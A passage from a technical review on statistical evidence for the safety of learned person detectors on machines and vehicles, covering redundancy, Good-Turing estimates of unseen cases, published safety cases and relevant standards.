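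Engineers can reduce this problem by recording the raw sensor data. Werling and colleagues do this on the test track, which lets them run each new software version on old recordings without repeating the experiments. They also recommend restricting developers' access to validation data. But the recordings become weaker evidence as a team uses them to repair its detector, as any tests would.

Recordings also become outdated as conditions change. In *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) mention face masks during the Covid-19 pandemic as a change that may require developers to retrain their systems. Clothes for sports or music events are another example.

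A new site changes the encounters as well, and pooling many sites can hide a bad one. A manufacturer might find an average of one miss per 10,000 encounters across 100 equally busy halls. That average could come from 99 halls where the detector misses nobody and one where it misses one person in 100. A claim about a particular hall needs trials in that hall, or good reasons to think that it resembles the others.

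### Two detectors and the price of independence

Redundancy promises a large saving, as in BMW's example with three sensors. If the arm stops when either of two detectors finds the worker, and both have the miss rate $p$ and fail independently, they miss the worker together with probability $p^2$. For the limit of one in 20 million, each detector may then miss one person in 4,500, which takes about 16,500 encounters to show. (The number is slightly above $3/p$ because both claims must hold together at 95 per cent confidence.)

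Gottschalk and colleagues calculate the same effect for cars. Two independent perception systems would reduce their most favourable figure from 1.5 trillion images to 52.2 million. If the failures have a correlation $\rho$, however, the probability of a joint failure is

$$p_{\text{both}}=p^2+\rho\,p\,(1-p).$$

For rare failures, $\rho$ is roughly the chance that one detector misses a person whom the other has already missed. A correlation of only 0.01 raises their figure for cars to 36.9 billion images. Applied to the robot arm, the formula gives:

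| Correlation of misses | Permitted miss rate per detector | Encounters needed without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 4,500 | 16,500 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 200,000 | 740,000 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 12 million | 44 million |

The last row is close to what Gottschalk and colleagues measured when they trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or everyday objects. The networks' errors had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.74. Different starting values or a different network design hardly changed it, while separate training data reduced it somewhat. Training the networks to fail on different images could bring the average correlation down to zero, but made each network less accurate. These networks got between 9 and 34 per cent of the images wrong, so the figures are weak evidence about detectors that rarely fail. They also do not apply directly to physically different sensors, such as a camera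 paired with a laser scanner.

The greater difficulty is proving that the sensors fail independently. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing a sufficiently low correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection in 1993 to separately written versions of a program, because experiments could not confirm that the versions were independent at such low failure rates. Engineers therefore get the saving in the table's first row only if they can justify independence in another way, for example from the physics of the sensors. Even that argument needs caution, because Werling and colleagues report that radar and laser sensors both sometimes have trouble distinguishing stationary objects from the background.

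### Counting what engineers already know

Bayesian methods start from what engineers believe about the failure rate before the trial and update this belief with the results. Werling and colleagues begin with every failure probability between 0 and 1 equally likely. After $f$ failures in $n$ trials, their estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{f+1}{n+2}.$$

With 30,000 encounters and no misses, this gives an estimated miss rate of about one in 30,000. That estimate is an average over the remaining uncertainty, and the 95 per cent upper limit is still one in 10,000. Assuming no prior knowledge of the miss rate therefore does not reduce the number of trials needed.

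Prior evidence reduces the number of random trials needed. If engineers judge that staged tests and an earlier, similar detector are equivalent to 20,000 miss-free encounters, another 10,000 will support the same claim as 30,000 without prior evidence. They cannot determine mathematically whether the earlier evidence deserves that weight, and for a retrained network it may deserve very little.

Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose using the confidence that a program contains no dangerous faults at all, which engineers can gain from careful development. A program without faults never fails, so only the remaining doubt contributes to the risk. Let $c$ be the confidence and $x$ the chance that a faulty program would have survived $r$ uses. The probability of a failure in the next $r$ uses, after $r$ successful ones, is

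$$\frac{(1-c)\,x\,(1-x)}{c+(1-c)\,x}.$$

With $c=0.9$ this is at most 2.6 per cent, whatever the failure rate of a faulty program, whereas the 1993 rule for a program we know nothing about gives 50 per cent. The approach suits a short program that experts can inspect line by line. It is of little use for a learned person detector, because hardly anyone would be 90 per cent sure that the detector will never miss a person.

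Two other Bayesian papers, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), allow for correlated results between trials, which would suit the hall with its 40 regular workers.

### Rare combinations and uncertain frequencies

Defenders of coverage can point out that a feasible random trial may omit rare conditions. Even 30,000 random encounters have only a 45 per cent chance of including the crouching worker in a fire suit, whom the covering set always includes. If the detector always misses such workers, those misses alone put its miss rate at 400 times the limit of one in 20 million.

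The two approaches can be combined. Nessler and colleagues accept that testers may draw critical situations more often than they occur, as long as they adjust the results with a precise mathematical argument. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. If a situation $x$ has the share $q(x)$ in ordinary use and $r(x)$ in the test, the estimate of the miss rate is

$$\hat m=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\frac{q(x_i)}{r(x_i)},$$

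where $y_i$ is 1 if the detector missed the person in encounter $i$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose 2 per cent of workers crouch, and the detector misses one in 100 of them but only one in 100,000 of the others. In 10,000 ordinary encounters the testers expect about two misses, so the typical error of their estimate is 69 per cent of the true rate. If they choose crouching workers for half of the encounters and count each miss among them as 0.04 of a miss, the error falls to 25 per cent.

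The gain depends on knowing where the misses are. If the misses occur in front of a grey machine instead, the testers have spent half of their trials on crouching workers for little benefit. The estimate is still correct on average, because the testers draw encounters at random within each group and every situation has some chance of selection. A poor list therefore makes this kind of trial less efficient but not invalid.

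Staged trials can provide rare situations faster still. In an illustrative example from Werling and colleagues, a vehicle partly blocks the lane about once in 50 hours of driving, so 1,000 natural encounters would take 50,000 hours. The team instead stages the scene 1,000 times on a test track, drawing the speeds, angles and distances at random from data recorded by customers' cars. The random draws vary only these recorded quantities. Everything else, such as the look of the dummy vehicle and the track's surroundings, stays much the same, so the trials can miss an unlisted factor, just as a covering set can.

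All of these methods require knowing how often different conditions occur in ordinary use, and proponents of coverage testing doubt that anyone knows this. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) compares vision systems with hardware, for which testers can pick several units more or less at random and subject them to similar stresses. A vision system is a single model that testers must try under many image conditions, and collecting a random sample of images is generally infeasible.

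Random sampling is easier in a factory hall, because testers can draw random moments from a year of recordings by its fixed cameras. But the sample reflects how often each condition occurred in the past year, and the claimed miss rate is for the next year.

If no situation becomes more than $k$ times as frequent as it was during the trial, the overall miss rate can grow at most $k$-fold, because each situation's contribution to it grows at most $k$-fold. Testers who expect some conditions to double in frequency can therefore halve the miss rate they aim to show, which takes twice as many encounters. No such $k$ exists for a situation that never occurred during the trial year, such as the arrival of the first visitor in a wheelchair.

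## Estimating how much has not yet been seen

A year of recordings from the factory hall may include no visitor in a wheelchair, but it still contains information about how often people unlike anyone recorded will turn up. Ecologists have a similar problem when they trap insects in a rainforest and want to know how likely the next one is to belong to a species they have not caught. Their methods offer a way to estimate $u$, the term in the formula for the overall miss rate that stands for the share of encounters outside the list.

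### Kinds that occur exactly once

Suppose engineers log 10,000 encounters and sort them into kinds, such as a kneeling worker in dark overalls under the lamps. A few kinds account for most of the encounters, but 12 kinds occur exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which also bears Alan Turing's name, gives the probability that the next encounter will be of a kind not yet in the log:

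$$\hat u=\frac{f_1}{n}=\frac{12}{10{,}000}=0.12\%,$$

where $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of encounters.

This works because the order of encounters makes no difference if they are independent and the hall does not change, so any encounter in the log was equally likely to come last. The last encounter was new only if its kind occurs nowhere else in the log. That is true of 12 encounters in 10,000, so the last one had a 12 in 10,000 chance of being new.

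The algebra gives the same result. If kind $j$ has probability $p_j$, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once is $\sum_j n\,p_j(1-p_j)^{n-1}$. Dividing by $n$ leaves

$$\sum_j p_j\,(1-p_j)^{n-1},$$

which is the probability that encounter number $n$ is of a kind absent from the $n-1$ before it. For the next encounter the estimate is therefore very slightly too high. Engineers need to know neither how many kinds exist nor how common each of them is.

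The estimate is uncertain when $f_1$ is small. Its typical error is about $\sqrt{f_1+2f_2}/n$, where $f_2$ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. With eight such kinds, the error is 0.05 per cent, nearly half of the estimate. Guarantees that hold for any set of frequencies are much weaker. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on discovery with AI, gives them an error of order $1/\sqrt n$, which for 10,000 encounters is about 1 per cent, eight times the estimate.

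The same reasoning extends to kinds that have occurred only rarely. The probability that the next encounter is of a kind seen exactly $k$ times is about $(k+1)f_{k+1}/n$. If eight kinds occurred twice and six occurred three times, the probability that the next encounter is of a kind seen at most twice is about (12 + 16 + 18)/10,000, or 0.46 per cent. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) proposes a measure of this sort for deployed machine learning, because a model may be unreliable in conditions with too few examples as well as in those with none.

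None of these figures is a miss rate. The detector may find every person of an unseen kind or miss them all. If it misses them all, those misses alone would occur in 0.12 per cent of encounters, which is 24,000 times the limit of one in twenty million. If the engineers also know that the detector missed nobody in the 10,000 encounters, the ordinary calculation limits the overall miss rate to 0.03 per cent, below the 0.12 per cent. But the estimate does not need the detector's results, so engineers can use it to judge how incomplete their list is before they have a detector. It still requires long observation, because if exactly one kind has been seen only once, the estimate reaches one in twenty million only after twenty million encounters.

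### New paths through an image program

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the estimate to *fuzzing*, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to make it crash. He treated each path an input can take through the program's code as a species. In one example, a fuzzer called AFL tested a program that reads JPEG images:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
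| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths taken by exactly one input | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of all paths already found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

No input crashed the program. Böhme defines species partly by whether an input causes a crash, so the first crash would have counted as a new species. The chance of a new species is therefore an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash.

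The last row relies on another formula from ecology, which also uses the number of species seen twice and estimates how many species exist in total. This formula was less dependable here. After 12 hours, the share of 77.6 per cent implied a total of about 6,370 paths, and after a day the estimate was about 5,200. AFL had found 5,392 by the end of a week, so the first estimate was apparently too high and the second was certainly too low. Estimating how often something new will happen is easier than estimating how many new things exist, because even a huge number of extremely rare kinds hardly changes how often something new happens.

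Böhme also forecast how much of the program's code AFL would reach. Most of his forecasts were within one percentage point, but ten minutes into the run he predicted 71.7 per cent for the fifteenth minute and the true figure was 83.3. AFL adapts its inputs to what it has already found, so the later inputs differed from the earlier ones. Böhme adds that his statistical claims cover only the inputs AFL can generate.

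### The coupon collector's rule

The *coupon collector's problem* is to calculate how many random packets of football stickers someone must buy to be fairly sure of a complete set. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) use it in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* to decide when to stop recording traffic. They sort the recorded scenes into types, such as lane changes and emergency braking, then add an imaginary unseen type and choose its probability, $p_{\text{new}}$. A simulation draws scenes at random until every type has appeared, and repeats this many times. They stop recording if the real collection is larger than the number of draws that is almost always enough and no new type has appeared.

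In one example, a collection has 50,000 scenes and 45 types. At 99 per cent confidence, the simulation requires 46,561 scenes for an imaginary type with a probability of one in 10,000, so the collection passes. A type ten times rarer would require about 513,000 scenes, and recording would have to continue. Three of the four sets of frequencies in the experiments are fictional, and the other comes from US traffic data.

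The formula for random trials without a failure gives almost the same answer, $4.61/p_{\text{new}}$, or about 46,000 scenes. The simulation gives a much larger number only when some *known* types are rarer than the imaginary one, because it also runs until those appear again. How long they take to reappear has no bearing on whether an unseen type exists.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied the rule to real data in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*. They used a neural network to sort 9,841 three-second scenes, filmed by drone over German motorways, into a number of categories that they chose. They then calculated how many scenes the rule requires for a new category with a probability of one in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence.

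| Categories in use | Scenes required |
|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 35,773 |

The same 9,841 scenes are thus complete with 64 categories but less than a third of the way to complete with 128. A difference of this size is about what one would expect if the rarest of the 128 categories contained a single scene. Roßberg and colleagues conclude that there is no reliable way yet to determine the right number of categories. They had balanced the data so that staying in lane and changing lanes to the left or right were about equally common, so the categories' frequencies are not those of ordinary traffic.

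Even a correct calculation rules out only one unseen kind at a time. Suppose 100 unseen kinds each have a probability of one in 10,000. After 46,000 encounters, each has a 1 per cent chance of still being unseen, so the chance that at least one is still missing is about 63 per cent. The rule also sets no limit on the combined share of kinds rarer than $p_{\text{new}}$.

### A hundred surprises or a hundred thousand

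Whether rare kinds matter in total depends on how many there are. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a slide deck by a specialist in self-driving car safety, compares two imaginary cases. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once in a million miles, and its developers drive a billion miles and repair every fault they find. The rows on kinds seen once and surprises found follow from his figures.

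| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds found | almost certainly all 100 | about 995 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | almost certainly none | about 990 |
| Average distance between surprises after repairs | practically unlimited | 1.01 million miles |

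In the second case, the developers repair nearly a thousand faults and the car is 1 per cent better. This is the kind of heavy tail that Abrecht and colleagues warn about. If all $K$ kinds are equally common and surprises arrive at the rate $r$, the rate after $n$ miles of testing and repair is

$$r\,e^{-nr/K},$$

so halving it takes about $0.69K/r$ miles. That is 69 million miles with 100 kinds and 69 billion with 100,000.

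The coupon collector's rule would be misleading in the second case. A billion miles of testing would rule out, with more than 99.99 per cent confidence, any unseen kind that occurs at least once in 100 million miles. That conclusion would be correct, but new kinds would keep appearing at 99 per cent of the original rate. The Good-Turing estimate distinguishes the two cases. In the second, 990 kinds would be seen once in a billion miles, which gives an estimate of one new kind every 1.01 million miles, exactly the remaining rate.

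Koopman chose these numbers to illustrate the argument, and the heading of his slide on heavy tails has a question mark. Some kinds of real surprises will be common, and repairs remove those quickly, so the rate of surprises usually falls fast at first and then more and more slowly. A fenced factory hall probably has a lighter tail than city streets, but this is a guess until someone counts how many surprises occur only once in the hall.

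### What counts as a new kind

All these estimates need a rule for deciding whether two encounters are of the same kind. The estimate is zero if all people count as one kind, because no encounter is ever new, and 100 per cent if every image is its own kind, because every encounter is new. The 0.12 per cent for the factory hall therefore depends on how the engineers wrote their list.

The rule also explains why an unlisted attribute goes unnoticed. One of Koopman's slides shows a detector that fails to find a person next to a light pole. In a log sorted by pose, clothing, lighting, occlusion and distance, a worker beside a pole belongs to the same kind as thousands of others, so the encounter doesn't add to the count of kinds seen once. An unlisted value of a listed attribute, such as the visitor's wheelchair, is easier to notice because whoever sorts the log has to create a new kind for it.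 Marko and colleagues go further and call any division of a vehicle's surroundings into relevant and irrelevant parts "inherently wrong", because anything physically possible can happen.

Roßberg and colleagues criticise the coverage measures that *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) proposes for recorded traffic. These measures describe scenes with tags that experts wrote in advance, so they cannot detect scenarios the tags do not cover. But the method of Roßberg and colleagues has a similar limit. It represents each scene by the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, so it could not separate rain from sunshine however many categories it used. Its network also assigns every scene to the nearest existing category, so it would not record even a very strange manoeuvre as new.

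Dependence between encounters can also distort the estimate. If a visitor in a wheelchair passes the arm fifteen times in one afternoon, the log records that kind fifteen times. If all 12 rare kinds came in such clusters, none would occur exactly once, and the estimate would drop to zero. Engineers can instead count the days on which each kind appears. If 12 kinds each appeared on only one of 250 working days, they should expect a new kind about once every 21 days. *Forking* (2026) measured the effect of such dependence on language data, where the estimate of how often familiar word sequences continue in a new way was 6 to 14 per cent too low. Errors of that size would hardly matter in a factory, but clustering there may be worse than in text.

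Finally, the estimate applies only to the source of the data. Hauer and colleagues warn that recording more traffic in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios that occur in the mountains. Likewise, an estimate of 0.12 per cent for one hall does not apply to the next customer's hall, or to the same hall after the company buys new overalls.

### Logging surprises in use

Engineers can avoid having to infer misses from unseen kinds by logging the misses themselves and sorting them by cause. The log of disagreements between the motion detector and the camera system at Fraunhofer would serve this purpose. Suppose 30,000 encounters produce 40 misses, a rate of one in 750, with 15 different causes, 9 of which occur only once. The Good-Turing estimate for misses from unseen causes is 9 in 30,000, or one in 3,333, so repairing all 15 known causes would reduce the miss rate by at most about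 three quarters. If 38 of the 40 misses had each had their own cause, repairs would reduce it by about 5 per cent, as in Koopman's second case.

Such a log does not depend on the original list of conditions, because reviewers or a program that searches for failing slices can name a cause after the miss. They may still group misses wrongly, and the log omits anyone both sensors missed.

The forecast also assumes that the repairs work. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, doubts this for some modern systems and cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo's driverless cars learn to stop for school buses. He also describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction sites. Yellow raincoats are not rare, so a log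 would probably have revealed them within days.

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, outline how a safety argument could use such a log. The operator would report unusual situations and near misses, and respond to them before a similar case causes harm. They see a weakness in this approach when similar cases occur close together. If everyone in the hall starts wearing new trousers on the same Monday, and the detector misses people in them, dozens of dangerous encounters may follow before anyone has reviewed the first.

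At 20 encounters an hour, 0.12 per cent means that one hall meets a new kind about every 42 hours, while a hundred similar halls would together meet more than two an hour. They also fill the log a hundred times faster, so a manufacturer who shares each discovery can fix the problem everywhere before most halls have encountered it. Marko and colleagues point out that monitoring produces far more data than engineers can examine, so they need to filter it, and a filter that looks only for known problems would discard the new ones.

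In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argues that if the tail is heavy, finding and fixing faults may never make a vehicle safe enough, so it also needs to recognise when it faces something unfamiliar. This is difficult because learned systems tend to be overconfident then. A robot arm can at least simply stop whenever the scene looks unlike its training data. Each stop adds an entry to the log, but this approach also causes more false alarms.

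## What safety cases and standards accept as evidence

Before a machine with a person detector goes into use, somebody has to sign a statement that it is safe enough. The statement is usually based on a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The evidence can include a record of the conditions tested and a measured miss rate. The most detailed published examples concern pedestrians on roads.

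### A pedestrian crossing in Britain

Researchers at Bosch and the University of York considered a self-driving car that approaches a British pedestrian crossing by day. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, start from a rule for the whole car, which must stop if a pedestrian is crossing, and derive from it what the detector has to do. When the car is 50 metres away, the detector must find everyone on the crossing or within a metre of it and place them within 50 centimetres of their true position. It may miss a person in no more than one of five images. (The researchers assume that the car travels at 60 km/h and loses 20 km/h each second. By these figures braking takes only 25 metres, so the other 25 are a margin of 1.5 seconds.)

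Fourteen further requirements concern the data. The images must show crossings and pedestrians of the kind found in Britain, from the position of the car's camera. They must include a "sufficient range" of weather, people, distances, occlusion and sensor faults, and no relevant group may be under-represented. The labelled boxes must contain the whole pedestrian and be at most 10 per cent larger than necessary.

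The researchers then compared this list with JAAD, a public collection recorded over 240 hours of driving in North America and Eastern Europe. Only the resolution and position of the cameras clearly met the requirements. JAAD had no British crossings, no people with disabilities, and nobody running, carrying an umbrella or wearing a waterproof jacket. It also had no fog or low sun, and most pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres.

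This audit shows that a list can reveal a gap before anyone has trained a detector. Someone thought about the British climate, looked for umbrellas and found none. The researchers do not give a coverage percentage, and nobody can calculate one from the word "sufficient".

They also trained a detector on JAAD and measured its *log-average miss rate*, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over several detection thresholds, from strict to lenient. This average is useful for comparing groups, but it is not the miss rate at the single threshold a car would use.

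| Height of the pedestrian in the image | Fully visible | 25–75% hidden | More than 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 pixels | 46.8% | 54.1% | 62.2% |
| 75–100 pixels | 20.2% | 28.9% | 36.5% |
| 100–200 pixels | 8.0% | 16.1% | 25.7% |
| 400–600 pixels | 10.8% | 21.2% | 31.0% |

Distant people appear small, so the detector did worst at the distances where the car has to decide whether to stop. Results for a single condition can also mislead. In snow, the rate for the smallest visible pedestrians fell to 39.3 per cent, but snow is unlikely to make people easier to detect. The difference may come from the places where the images were taken, since there are only five and most of the videos come from one of them. The snow was also lying on the ground rather than falling.

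The requirement closest to a miss rate per encounter allows at most one miss in five images. The researchers could not test it because they had no software to evaluate whole sequences. They also had no images from worn or scratched lenses. None of the requirements specifies how often the car may fail to stop for someone. The paper shows why this detector is not ready, but meeting every requirement would still leave the rate of dangerous misses unknown.

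### A complete safety case for a simulated car

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg et al., 2022) adapts many of these requirements for a full safety case, published with the software and data. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and exists only in a driving simulator. When its radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a small version of the detector YOLOv5 checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A *safety cage*, which includes a second network that measures how much an image differs from the training data, can overrule the detector to prevent needless braking.

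The team made the conditions narrow enough to list: a rural road in clear daylight, a car at no more than 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. They also replaced "sufficient" in the York requirements with full ranges, such as all distances from 10 to 100 metres. Eight simulated figures each walked 616 routes, giving 4,928 scenes. The routes across the road combine every listed speed, angle, starting distance and side, so the data cover this part of the list completely.

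Reviewers inspected the requirements independently. The team used the overlap between their findings to estimate how much work remained, the way ecologists estimate an animal population from repeated catches. The inspection also led to two new requirements, on pedestrians' size and appearance.

The developers trained the detector on three figures, two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. Engineers who had not worked on the model then tested it on three others: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The table gives the share of pedestrian images in which the system found nobody, calculated from the published counts.

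| Slice | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Closer than 50 metres | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| Woman | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Construction worker | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Person at the edge of the image | 16% | 22% |

Most misses of the child were beyond 80 metres, outside the range covered by the team's claims. Within 50 metres, the system easily met the limit of 7 per cent. But the safety cage raised misses in this range from 165 to 2,927, and 92 per cent of the additional misses were of the construction worker. The cage apparently rejected him as too unlike the three people in the training data. The paper lists him under "male pedestrians", but he is the only man in the test data, so his clothing is at least as plausible a cause as his sex.

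For a person on the road, this may be worse than the percentage suggests, because SMIRK permanently ignores an object once its safety cage rejects it. The team wanted a cage because, according to its hazard analysis, needless emergency braking can kill and the driver cannot prevent it, while a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses. A robot arm has no driver, and its needless stops are far less dangerous, so an unfamiliar image should make it stop.

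Another requirement, as the team worded it, allows the system to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1 per cent of five-image sequences. With the safety cage, the system did so in 2.3 per cent of sequences, which exceeds the limit. The results table, however, lists the limit as 3 per cent and so marks the requirement as met.

The limits are also only loosely connected to safety. The team took the required accuracy of 93 per cent from an example in York's guidelines for machine learning and then found it workable in its own tests. It did not derive the requirement from a tolerable number of accidents. The 202,712 test images with a pedestrian come from only 1,848 walks by three figures, so they are strong evidence only about those three.

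### Twenty-five drives

Borg and colleagues also tested the whole system in simulated drives. They listed six attributes, whose values form 2,430 combinations, and used a program to generate 25 drives meant to cover every pair of values. But 25 drives are too few, because the six simulated figures and five walking directions alone form 30 pairs, and each drive contains only one of them. The published drives include only 21 of the 30. They never show the construction worker walking straight towards the car or straight away from it. Anyone with the list can find a mistake like this by counting the pairs.

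SMIRK began to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 drives. The car still hit the pedestrian in two of them because the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop in time. In one of these, its speed fell only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second. Another 25 drives with slightly altered values also passed. Even if all 50 drives had been independent samples of real traffic, they would support only the claim that the miss rate is below about 6 per cent.

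SMIRK has all 34 items of evidence that the York guidelines prescribe, but its team forbids any use in a real vehicle. The team acknowledges that scenes in the simulator hardly vary except for the clouds, and that all pedestrians have the same radar signature. No company would take responsibility for SMIRK on a road. Those in the project were so reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability that the team removed most traces of who had contributed what.

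### Three projects for industry

The published industrial projects contain less evidence. Kurzidem and colleagues give a miss rate, the 25 per cent of images described earlier, but no coverage percentage. They consider it infeasible to prove safety from measured rates alone because there are too few test samples, so they also require the detector to have certain properties. For example, adding a tiny amount of noise to clear images must cause no more than 0.01 per cent new errors. Meeting this requirement is useful evidence of stability, but a stable detector can still miss the same worker every time.

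Besides the motion detector, they rely on several camera views to handle occlusion and suggest more varied training images to handle unusual clothing. They leave the miss rate of the improved system to a later round of development.

Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype with the same combination of a learned detector and conventional motion detection. The arm runs at full speed while people are in an outer zone, slows when someone enters a middle zone and stops when someone comes closer. Carts do not affect its speed. The institute promises reliable detection of people in difficult situations, but the description gives no coverage figure or miss rate. At the end of 2025 the institute discussed the project with machine builders and the German inspection organisation TÜV. It calls the safety of AI components an open issue.

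The Swedish bachelor's thesis *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product* (Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, 2026) sets numerical targets for both kinds of evidence. The work, done with the research institute RISE, concerns a camera that unlocks the gate to a dangerous machine only for authorised people. The camera must identify people as well as detect them, so its dangerous error is admitting an unauthorised person.

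The thesis requires the data to cover at least 30 per cent of the input space, but it describes this space in prose, so it is unclear what to count. It also requires the system to admit at most 1 per cent of unauthorised people. The students reason that, with about ten uses a year, this means at most one wrong admission in ten years. That is about 11 per million hours. The thesis assigns this function to Performance Level c, which allows 3 dangerous failures per million hours, so the target is nearly four times too lenient if every wrong admission counts as a dangerous failure.

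The best versions classified about 97.5 per cent of the test images correctly. If the roughly 180 test images were split evenly between the classes, only about 30 belonged to the "unknown" class, which the system must reject. Correctly rejecting 30 out of 30 independent images would still be compatible with a false acceptance rate of 9.5 per cent, and it takes 299 images without an error to support a rate of 1 per cent. The students say the unknown class contains things such as static background, objects and noise, which are poor substitutes for strangers. They acknowledge that visitors, children and contractors are missing and that they had no independent test data, and they call their system a conceptual demonstration.

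### What the standards require

Standards for machinery and for road vehicles treat the two kinds of evidence differently.

| Document | Scope | Coverage of conditions | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13849-1 and ISO 10218:2025 | Machine controls, industrial robots | No coverage measure | Hourly limit for each safety function |
| IEC TS 62998-1 | Sensors that protect people | No percentage | Through the Performance Level |
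| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | Analysis and tests of known hazardous scenarios | Residual risk, including unknown scenarios |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Coverage of the operating domain | Targets that the developer sets |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions | Guidance only | Guidance only |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery on the EU market | No percentage | No figure |

For a robot's protective stop, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 normally leads to level d. Engineers usually check a device against level d's hourly failure limit by calculating from the failure rates of its electronic and mechanical parts, and they control software faults through rules for design, review and testing. They do not usually watch people approach machines to get the measured rate that critics of coverage demand. A level d certificate for a laser scanner therefore does not mean that anyone observed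 it for millions of hours.

Kurzidem and colleagues report that the machinery standards mainly require AI to meet the same requirements as conventional software, with little advice on suitable models or measures. This leaves a gap because a detector's misses are systematic, like software faults, but a reviewer cannot find them by reading millions of network weights. The hourly failure calculation for the hardware does not include them either.

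IEC TS 62998-1 covers sensors that protect people and focuses particularly on systematic failures, so it is closer to the problem. Kurzidem and colleagues used it with ISO 13849-1 to set the level for their learned component. The IEC (2022) specification for protective devices with stereo cameras refers to it for matters that the specification does not cover.

Among these documents, ISO 21448 comes closest to requiring both kinds of evidence. Engineers look for the *triggering conditions* that make a system behave dangerously even when no part is defective, and they test the known ones. They must also evaluate the risk from unidentified hazardous scenarios and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard does not set a single acceptable rate for all functions, so the manufacturer has to justify its own. It applies to road vehicles, but a machine builder can borrow the method.

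ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. Developers define safety requirements, collect data, choose and evaluate a model, and reduce the problems they find. They repeat these steps until the evidence supports an *assurance argument*, which connects each safety claim to its evidence. The data must have properties such as completeness, representativeness and independence. The document requires well-defined coverage but leaves others to set its boundaries. The Swedish students' 30 per cent is an example of how arbitrary the number can be when developers have to choose it themselves.

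ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in functional safety and applies beyond vehicles, but as a technical report it gives information and sets no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in development when Kurzidem and colleagues wrote, and they considered it the most promising of the upcoming standards.

The EU Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires an independent body, rather than the manufacturer alone, to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It sets no required coverage percentage or maximum miss rate, so the assessor has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. It is debatable whether a detector that no longer learns after delivery counts as "self-evolving".

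### Cameras with a certified level

Some cameras already have a Performance Level. *SICK launches ‘first’ 3D ToF camera with PL c* (Allinson, 2023) reports level c for the safeVisionary2, a camera with a safety range of two metres for mobile robots and other machines. Industrial Production's *3D camera system* reports level d for cameras by Tofmotion, which detect objects that enter a danger zone.

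Both are time-of-flight cameras, which measure the distance to each visible point by timing how long the light they emit takes to return. To protect a zone this way, a camera only has to detect that something is there, so a cart in the zone will also stop the machine. Clothing and posture matter much less than they would if the camera had to recognise a person, although how much light a surface reflects can still matter. A level granted for this measurement does not extend to a neural network that a customer runs on the camera's images.

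These certificates are therefore no precedent for a learned person detector. According to Kurzidem and colleagues, technical and legislative problems still prevent the use of AI in safety-critical industrial settings. Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif built a system that detects workers and their joints by redundant methods, and they report that it stopped a robot before any collision in a realistic trial. They conclude that AI in this role is "not impossible". That is a reasonable claim from a trial, but a laboratory demonstration does not remove the technical and legislative problems, and it falls far short of establishing a Performance Level.

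DGUV (2026), the umbrella organisation of the German statutory accident insurers, has applied a new test principle to person detection systems since 1 February 2026. The principle refers to standards for object detection on earth-moving machines and for pedestrian dummies. Tests with dummies can establish that a system detects them under stated conditions, but an hourly failure rate would need further evidence. ADAC's trials showed how much the result can depend on what the dummy wears.

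### Which component carries the safety claim

A manufacturer that cannot prove the learned detector's miss rate can base the safety claim on a conventional sensor instead. In the simplest arrangement, a certified sensor stops the arm when anything comes close, and the learned detector slows the arm earlier so that it rarely has to stop abruptly. The detector then needs no Performance Level, because the certified sensor still stops the arm in time if the detector misses a worker.

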